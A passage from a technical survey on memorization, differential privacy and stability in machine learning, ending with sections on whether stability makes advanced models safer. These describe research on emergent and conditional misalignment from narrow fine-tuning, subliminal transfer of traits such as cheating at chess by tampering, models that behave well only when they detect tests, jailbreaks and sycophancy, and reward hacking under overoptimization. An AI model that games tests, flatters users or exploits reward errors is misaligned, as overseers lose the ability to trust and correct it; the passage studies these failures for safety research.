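to the error, compared with the best possible learner. Here τ is the expected population share of a subgroup seen exactly once, about 0.000028 for the beetles. Feldman also considers 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their subgroup. Failing to fit them adds about 7 points to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

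A model also has to memorize some wrong labels. If a subgroup has only one example and labels are usually right, the best choice is to fit that label, even though it may be wrong. The model can use the other examples to identify a wrong label when the subgroup has many.

The argument assumes that learning one example changes the predictions for the rest of its subgroup. This holds for nearest-neighbour rules and for some linear classifiers in high dimensions, and it is plausible for neural networks. In 2020, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers. They estimated which training labels the networks had memorized, and found a mix of mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual images. Removing the memorized examples from the training set significantly lowered test accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training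 set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the network much less accurate on the test image.

### How much a learner has to remember

Feldman's theorem covers only the memorization of labels. In 2021, Gavin Brown and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which every accurate learner has to retain a constant fraction of the information in its training data, most of it irrelevant to the task. Later work examined how much less a learner has to retain when it has more data.

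*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies a learner that must tell members of a cluster from background noise. The paper counts only excess memorization, meaning information about the sample beyond what the sample shows about the cluster. Suppose each example has 10,000 coordinates, and two members of the cluster have a correlation of 0.01 in each coordinate. Each bit the model keeps about a training example then gives at most 0.01², or 0.0001, bits about a new member. Recognizing a new member takes about one bit, so the model must keep about 10,000 bits about a single training example.

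With d coordinates and n examples of the cluster, the memorization requirement falls to about d/n bits, which is about 100 bits in total at n = 100. For this problem, collecting more data is the only way to memorize less without losing accuracy. On the problem that Brown and colleagues introduced, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2^(2n).

In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) asked whether an adversary who sees the model can tell which records were in the training set. In some convex problems, about 1/α² examples are enough to come within α of the lowest possible loss. But for every learner that achieves this, the adversary can confidently identify on the order of 1/α² training examples on some population. A learner that uses no more data than necessary therefore exposes a constant fraction of it. Regularized learning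 is uniformly stable on such problems, so uniform stability can't prevent this exposure.

*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows how to replace a learner that memorizes with one that doesn't, at a comparable generalization error, by randomly projecting the model to fewer dimensions and compressing it. This result is consistent with the theorem by Attias and colleagues only if the replacement falls outside the class of learners their theorem covers, for example because of the form of its output.

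Memorization can also be necessary without any rare subgroups. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, studied linear regression with at least as many coefficients as examples. In the simplest case, the true values are independent and normally distributed with variance V, and the measurements add noise with variance σ². The best possible predictor then has an average squared training error of

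σ⁴ / (V + σ²).

With V = 1 and σ² = 0.1, this is 0.009, or 9% of the noise level, so an optimal predictor fits the training data almost exactly. With σ² = 10, it is 9.1, or 91% of the noise level, and a predictor that fitted the data closely would do worse. Close fitting is also harmful, except at very low noise, if the analyst knows that only a few coefficients are important.

### Small groups lose more

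Limiting memorization affects some groups of people more than others, because a model's accuracy on rare subgroups depends on memorization. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019 that differentially private training lowers accuracy more for groups with less training data.

Feldman's model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two groups each consist of 5,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. One group supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. With ten classes and ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, privacy adds at least 1.5 points of error for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. The number of subgroups also matters. For a group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subgroups, the added error would be 3.1 points.

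A developer could choose a larger ε for the smaller group, but its members would then have less privacy. Other limits on memorization can also raise error unevenly. In 2020, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that compressing neural networks raised error most on unusual examples.

### Language models trained with privacy

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight model trained this way at the time. A common alternative is to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, but this leaves the much larger pretraining dataset unprotected.

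VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Seven copies in seven sequences have a combined ε of 14, which allows the probability of a training outcome to change by a factor of 1.2 million. A person whose details appear on many websites gets similarly weak protection. The guarantee also covers replacing a sequence with a blank one, so replacing it with another sequence counts as two changes.

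This δ is high by the standard in the section on differential privacy. The 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly larger than 1/n. Even an algorithm that published one random sequence in full would therefore satisfy the guarantee with the stated ε and δ. DP-SGD doesn't behave like this, and one can also state its guarantee with a smaller δ and a larger ε.

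Private training used large batches because they make the noise smaller relative to the gradient. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, and the model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, roughly four passes through the dataset.

To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches, which they defined as continuations that differed by at most 10%. All the earlier Gemma models trained without privacy showed some memorization. Like a privacy audit, this test can find leaks but can't rule out those that another attack would reveal.

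The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last three rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which used FactScore, the percentage of claims in a generated text that a reference source supports.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
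|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, texts about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, texts about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| FactScore, pretraining dataset | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

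Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. Their model, VaultGemma, used the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between it and Gemma 3.

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, where its score is less than a third of Gemma 3's, and least on SIQA. Feldman's argument predicts this pattern, since a model can learn social common sense from many examples but may see an obscure fact only once.

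Differential privacy limits how well a model can learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence. Suppose one sequence states a stranger's birthday, and the trained model always accepts that date as true. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, a model trained with that sequence replaced by another must still accept the date with probability at least e^(−2), or 13.5%. If every date is equally likely to be the true one, a model that always accepts the right birthday will also accept at least 49 of the 364 wrong dates on average. The limit is looser for a fact that appears in many sequences, because group privacy allows those sequences a larger combined effect.

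Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, proved a similar limit for any model with a restricted memory. They consider arbitrary facts that are rare among the plausible claims. If a model keeps on average at most R units of information per fact (measured with natural logarithms) and recognizes every fact, it must accept false claims at a rate of at least

e^(−R).

R has to be at least 5.9, or about 8.5 bits per person, for the model to accept fewer than one wrong birthday per person. A stricter threshold would make the model accept fewer false claims, but it would also make it reject some true ones. Xu and colleagues also show that a model can have a small generalization gap and still accept false claims, because rules learned from other facts don't help with arbitrary ones.

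### Private training with malicious participants

Several hospitals may want to train a model together without giving their records to anyone. Each hospital, or worker, computes gradients on its own data and sends them to a central server. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, studied this arrangement when some workers are malicious and the server, though it follows the rules, may try to learn about the records it doesn't see. They proved that the training error is at least about

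d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²,

where n is the number of workers, f the number of malicious ones, m the number of records each holds, and d the number of model parameters. G measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from each other.

The first term is the error from requiring privacy alone. Since no worker trusts the server, each must add noise to its own messages, with a total variance of about d/(ε²m²). Averaging over n workers divides this by n. A trusted server could instead pool all nm records and add noise once, which would make the error n times smaller than it is after averaging. The third term is the error from requiring robustness alone, which arises because malicious workers can pose as honest ones with unusual data.

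The middle term appears only when the algorithm has to be both private and robust. Noise makes honest messages vary more, so false messages are harder to spot. For the proof, Allouah and colleagues fix the data of all but one worker, with f of these workers reporting −1 and the others +1. The server can't tell who is honest, so its answer has to be accurate for every possible group of n − f honest workers. One can therefore use the answer to estimate the remaining worker's average, with an error at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the algorithm's error. But under privacy, any such estimate must have an error of at least about 1/(ε²m²), so the algorithm's error must be at least about (f + 1)/(n − f) times that amount.

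With a trusted server, by contrast, the results on corrupted data showed that privacy and robustness can support each other. The server can examine the exact records for outliers before it adds noise.

The size of the conflict depends on how many parameters the model has. The middle term is f/d times the first, so with 20 malicious workers and 5 parameters it is four times as large, but with a million parameters it is 50,000 times smaller. For a neural network, the extra error could therefore be negligible compared with the error due to privacy alone. Allouah and colleagues designed an algorithm that reaches the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for smooth and strongly convex losses. However, at each step it has to compare every group of n − f workers, and with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. Known faster methods, such as taking the median of each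 coordinate, have guarantees in which the middle term is d times larger.

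## Whether more stability would make advanced models safer

Stability costs data, accuracy and computation, but the price might be worth paying if it prevented serious failures in advanced AI models. A model is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. The best case for stability as a means to alignment has five premises:

1. Small or irrelevant changes in data or prompts cause some large failures.
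2. Developers can write down which changes are small or irrelevant.
3. Limiting the effect of those changes on a model's behaviour prevents the harm.
4. The limit doesn't block changes that people want.
5. The same guarantee also serves privacy, generalization and robustness, so developers pay for it only once.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.) Every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence as a quick way to make money. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on flawed code when the requests explained that it was for teaching. The researchers called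 the effect emergent misalignment. A short explanation in each request apparently determined whether it occurred. The argument that more stability would make models safer depends on this kind of sensitivity to training data.

The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. They then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both of the random seeds tried.

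*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect with incorrect advice in several other domains, using 6,000 examples for each. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Harmless data can also produce answers that count as misaligned. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, reports misalignment rates of 5.9% after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% on scatological ones. A rate of about 5% is weak evidence unless researchers compare it with a control. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the harmful answers caused most of the misalignment in the other models.

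A guarantee about single records would not have prevented the misalignment reported in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). A model fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate, which suggests that the model was already insensitive to most single examples. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced about the same rate as the full set, but 1% was too little.

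Limiting the effect of 295 examples to a factor of e would require an ε of about 0.003, by the group-privacy arithmetic for poisoned documents. But in these experiments the bad examples make up the entire fine-tuning set. Limiting the effect of all 5,900 to the same factor requires an ε of 1/5,900, and fine-tuning could then teach the model very little, whether good or bad.

Some measures that improve stability did reduce misalignment. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned, stopping training early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Both measures shrink the sum of step sizes in the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues.

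They may work partly because the model learns less from the bad data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that broad misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better behaviour at the same training loss.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Also in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a typical experiment:

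1. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before. In the original experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

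Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without it.

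Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about LoRA, because they observed the effect in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights. The effect also appeared between models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data, size and architecture, though it was usually weaker. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When both the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

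More complex behaviour can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game that it could win only by tampering. They then trained students on 100,000 number sequences from this teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered towards cheating.

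The size of the data change in subliminal learning depends on how the distance between datasets is measured. Numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats look ordinary to a reader, but nearly every record differs from what a teacher without that preference would generate. A stability guarantee based on the number of changed records therefore gives no useful limit on how much the trained model can change.

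A statistical distance between datasets might be more informative. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in another family of models. Much of the signal can therefore be an ordinary difference in frequencies. Stability would rule out the effect if datasets with the same meaning counted as close, but DP-SGD gives no guarantee for that kind of distance.

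Removing suspicious text is not a reliable alternative. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied student models that write their own training text and learn from a misaligned teacher's assessment of it. The students became misaligned even when the researchers filtered the data.

### Deciding which changes are irrelevant

Failures caused by prompts fit the argument better. A model is sycophantic if it adopts a user's mistaken opinion, for example by agreeing that 2 + 2 = 5 because the user prefers that answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse, for example by framing it as role-play. In both cases, the model would respond well to the plain request, but added text makes it respond badly.

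Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore such additions. Their more effective method against jailbreaks works as follows:

1. Choose plain prompts to which the model responds well, such as harmful requests that it refuses.
2. Record the model's own responses.
3. Wrap each prompt in distracting text, such as a role-play or a user's opinion.
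4. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the wrapped prompt.

A second method matches the model's internal activations instead of its responses. It compares the activations over the words that end both the plain and wrapped prompts.

The table shows the results of jailbreak training for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so they don't represent ordinary use.

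| Test | Before training | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training against sycophancy had fewer side effects. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided it 86.0% of the time before it learned to match responses and 89.2% afterward. For Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, the rate rose from 62.1% to 74.0%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by about one percentage point or less in both models.

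In the general definition of stability, this amounts to setting the distance between a plain prompt and its wrapped version to zero, so the model should respond to both in the same way. Training makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so an attacker may still find a wrapper that works.

People have to decide which additions to a prompt should be assigned a distance of zero. A user's preference matters when the model recommends a restaurant, but not when it does a sum. A model that learned to ignore personal remarks like "I like answer A" could be dangerous, because it might also ignore "I'm allergic to penicillin", which has the same form. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to supply the plain prompts, the wrappers, and the filter that keeps only prompts with good responses.

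Research on fairness has met the same problem. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, calls a classifier M fair if, for any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) is the distribution of possible decisions about x, D is a distance between such distributions, and d measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the decision. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart under d and D is total variation distance, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Someone must supply d before the definition can be applied.

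*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs of people. No method based on such a sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee. A million applicants form about 500 billion pairs, and experts who score 10,000 of them see one pair in 50 million. Consistency training also uses a sample of pairs, in this case pairs of prompts, and there are far more possible prompts than applicants in any group.

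A defender of stability can reply that developers don't need a complete distance. Ordinary fine-tuning also relies on their judgement about which responses are good, and a short list of clearly irrelevant wrappers was enough to stop most of the jailbreaks in these tests. That holds for changes that developers can recognize and imitate, but there is no guarantee for changes that nobody thought to list.

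### Stable models that still cause harm

Limited sensitivity doesn't imply good behaviour. A training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same harmful model is perfectly stable. *Fairness Through Awareness* notes that a classifier satisfies its fairness condition if it treats everyone identically, however badly. Consistency training has the same weakness, since training a model to match its own unsafe response would make it consistently unsafe. For this reason, Irpan and colleagues trained only on prompts where the original behaviour was safe. Stability can extend good behaviour to more situations, but something else has to produce that behaviour.

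A stable algorithm can also preserve biases that most people share. Differential privacy, for example, is designed to preserve facts about a population, including its shared biases. Imagine that 10,000 people each compare a flattering answer with a frank one, and 70% prefer the flattering one. Replacing one person's choice changes this share by at most 0.01 percentage points. Even with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the published share will be between 69.7% and 70.3% about 95% of the time. A model trained to maximize approval would learn to flatter people, and repeating the survey with a new group would give the same result.

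Generalization theorems also assume that future cases come from the same population as the training data. Suppose a model always fails on a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of that population. These failures add only 0.001 to its population error, which a stable learner's training error would estimate well. If the same kind of request makes up half of the model's work after release, the model will fail at least half the time. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their assumption no longer holds.

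A more worrying possibility is a model that behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour depend on a cue, though they didn't study awareness of tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When they instructed the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%.

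In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip. Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples also did not remove conditional misalignment from models trained on insecure code.

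A model like this could satisfy several definitions of stability. Each training record may have little effect on the model, and training on any new sample may produce the same conditional behaviour. Its responses may also be constant in a small region around each test prompt. A consistency requirement would rule out the behaviour only if developers paired prompts with and without the cue, so they would have to know or guess the cue. Random testing may also miss it. If the cue occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test on 1,000 prompts misses it about 90% of the time. If the model reacts to signs of testing, realistic test prompts may lack the conditions under which it misbehaves.

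### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to make language models more helpful. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the language model to get a high predicted reward. The error of the reward model has two parts:

learned reward − intended reward = (learned reward − reward that unlimited comparisons would teach) + (reward that unlimited comparisons would teach − intended reward).

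The first bracket is sampling error. A stable method for training the reward model can reduce it, because the result depends less on the particular comparisons in the sample. The second bracket is the error from a wrong target. If people overrate a confident tone by 0.3 points, that error remains no matter how many comparisons the developer collects or how stable the method is.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, studied the effect of training a language model to increase its learned reward, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold reward rose and then fell, even though its learned reward kept increasing.

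Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the possible gain. Let K be the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and those of the starting model. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, the average gain is then at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

Choosing the best t gives a limit of σ√(2K). They trace this square-root law to Daniel Russo and James Zou's work on adaptive data analysis, since picking an answer by its estimated reward is much like picking a finding because it looked good on the sample.

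The amount of data sets another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average only a share p suits any given prompt. The best of N normal values is on average at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The gain is therefore at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit to only 4.7. Aouad and colleagues found that a law of this form closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

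In these experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the labels had no consistent bias relative to the target. The experiments therefore show what more data can do when raters' preferences match the target.

Even a reward model that is accurate on its own training data can fail after optimization. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, divide the total error into a sampling error, an error from the shift in the model's answers, and an error from a technical approximation in training. They prove that the shift contributes at most

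C · √(average squared error on the reward model's training data),

where C measures how far the new answers have moved from that data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model rates 1% of answers as perfect when they are worthless, but is right about all the others. Its average squared error is 0.01, and the square root of this is 0.1. A language model that learns to write only those answers has C = 10, so the bound is 1, and the actual error is also 1.

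Sampling error can be much smaller. Their bound on it is about 0.04 for a language model fixed in advance and tested on 10,000 prompts, with eight answers to each and typical settings. A recent analysis of RLHF by Li and colleagues uses algorithmic stability, but it assumes that the reward model is linear.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward they maximize, equal to η times K, the model's KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty limits how far the model can move and therefore how much it can exploit errors of either kind. If the errors are normally distributed under the starting model with standard deviation s, the average overestimate can rise by at most s√(2K). The gain in true reward is limited in a similar way, so a stricter penalty also reduces the benefit of training.

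The guarantee fails if enormous errors are too common. Suppose one in a trillion of the starting model's answers gets a reward a million points too high. A new model could give such an answer once in 1,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its KL divergence from the starting model would be only 0.02, but its average learned reward would rise by 1,000 points. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that errors with such heavy tails allow unlimited learned reward with no real improvement over the starting model. The reward models they tested seemed to have lighter tails, though future ones might not.

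A penalty may also fail to help in ordinary cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty raised the learned reward for a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

KL-regularized training can nevertheless satisfy differential privacy without any added noise. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, start from the exact solution of the penalized problem, which gives answer a a probability proportional to

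π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/η),

where π₀(a) is its probability under the starting model and r(a) is its learned reward. Suppose that changing one record can change any reward by at most Δ. By the same argument as for the inverse-sensitivity mechanism, each answer's probability then changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/η), so one sampled answer is differentially private with ε = 2Δ/η. With Δ = 0.001 and η = 0.05, ε is 0.04.

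For RLHF, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the comparisons cover every direction of those features well. They protect only the label recording which answer a person preferred. In a favourable case with 100 features, 100,000 comparisons and η = 0.1, their formula gives an ε of about 0.17.

The theorem covers one answer to one prompt. By simple composition, 1,000 answers have a total ε of about 170, which gives no useful protection. The theorem also doesn't cover publishing the model's weights, and it needs a close approximation to the exact solution, which is hard to compute for a language model. Most importantly for alignment, the proof doesn't depend on whether the reward is right. Increasing η makes the answers more private by keeping them closer to the starting model, including its faults.

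### Changes that should matter

Some small changes to a prompt should have large effects. "Now delete the files" and "Never delete the files" differ by one word. If a model's probability of deleting the files could change by at most 10 percentage points for each replaced word, lowering it from 98% to 2% would take at least ten replacements.

The text classifier that votes over thinned copies illustrates the conflict. If it keeps each word with probability 5%, replacing nine words cannot overturn a 90% vote. But only about 5% of the copies contain the word "never", so replacing "now" with "never" shifts the vote by at most 5 points. The certificate then proves that this replacement cannot change the classifier's output. This may be acceptable for detecting spam, but not for deciding whether an agent should continue a task.

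A single training record can also be vital. Suppose one document reports that two common medicines are lethal together, and a model trained without it would warn about the combination 1% of the time. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the document can raise this to at most 2.7%. A developer who recognizes its importance could include ten copies, because group privacy allows them a much larger combined effect. But someone would have to find the document first, and large datasets are useful partly because developers don't have to read every record.

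A KL penalty can block corrections in the same way. Suppose the starting model obeys a stop instruction 1% of the time, and a developer wants to raise this to 90%, which multiplies the odds of obeying by 891. With a KL penalty of weight η, the reward for obeying must then exceed the reward for every alternative by 6.8η. This difference is 0.68 at η = 0.1, but 6.8 at η = 1, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

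Models should be stable only to irrelevant changes, and consistency training aims for this. But each requirement that a model ignore certain changes needs a matching requirement that it respond to the changes that should matter. In experiments by Irpan and colleagues, models that resisted jailbreaks better also refused more harmless requests. The researchers expected that adding examples of harmless requests with good answers would help, and they warned that models might learn to ignore too much information.

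A detail in a prompt should sometimes change one part of a model's behaviour but not another. For example, a model should answer a request for insecure code differently if the code is for teaching. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with explanations that it was for teaching, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. Separating these cases requires a rule for which behaviour may change, as well as a measure of distance between prompts.

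### One guarantee for several aims

The strongest case for a shared guarantee is mathematical. Post-processing lets a later program use a private model without a new privacy proof. Composition lets a developer add up the privacy loss of thousands of training steps. The same tools can combine noise during training with noise at prediction time to certify predictions against backdoors. A single private training run also gives a generalization bound and some protection against a few false records.

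However, the same ε gives very different protection depending on the aim. The table is for ε = 2 and δ = 0, with each training document counted as one record and losses assumed to be between 0 and 1.

| Aim | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Hide whether one document was in the training data | An attacker who starts with even odds is right at most 88% of the time |
| Generalize to new documents | The expected gap is at most 0.76 |
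| Resist 250 poisoned documents | The probability of a backdoor can grow by a factor of e^500 |
| Learn from one vital document | The probability of a correct warning can grow by a factor of at most 7.4 |
| Resist a misleading prompt | None |
| Correct a bias that all raters share | None |

Lowering ε strengthens the first three guarantees but limits what the model can learn from the vital document. Resistance to misleading prompts requires noise or training aimed at the prompt, which also reduces accuracy. The privacy budget has to cover every use of the private data. If a developer has a total ε of 2 and uses half of it to choose settings, only 1 remains for training the final model, which then requires about twice as much noise.

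Improving one kind of stability can weaken another. Song and colleagues found that adversarial training can make it easier to tell which records a model was trained on. Adding noise to protect privacy can reduce this leakage, but the combined method is a new algorithm that needs its own proof and has its own drawbacks.

Weak equivalence doesn't avoid these drawbacks, because it may also require a different algorithm. A developer can't assume that an existing private model has the other properties. Black-box tests can rarely establish stability for a large model, so each guarantee has to come from a proof about the training or prediction procedure in use.
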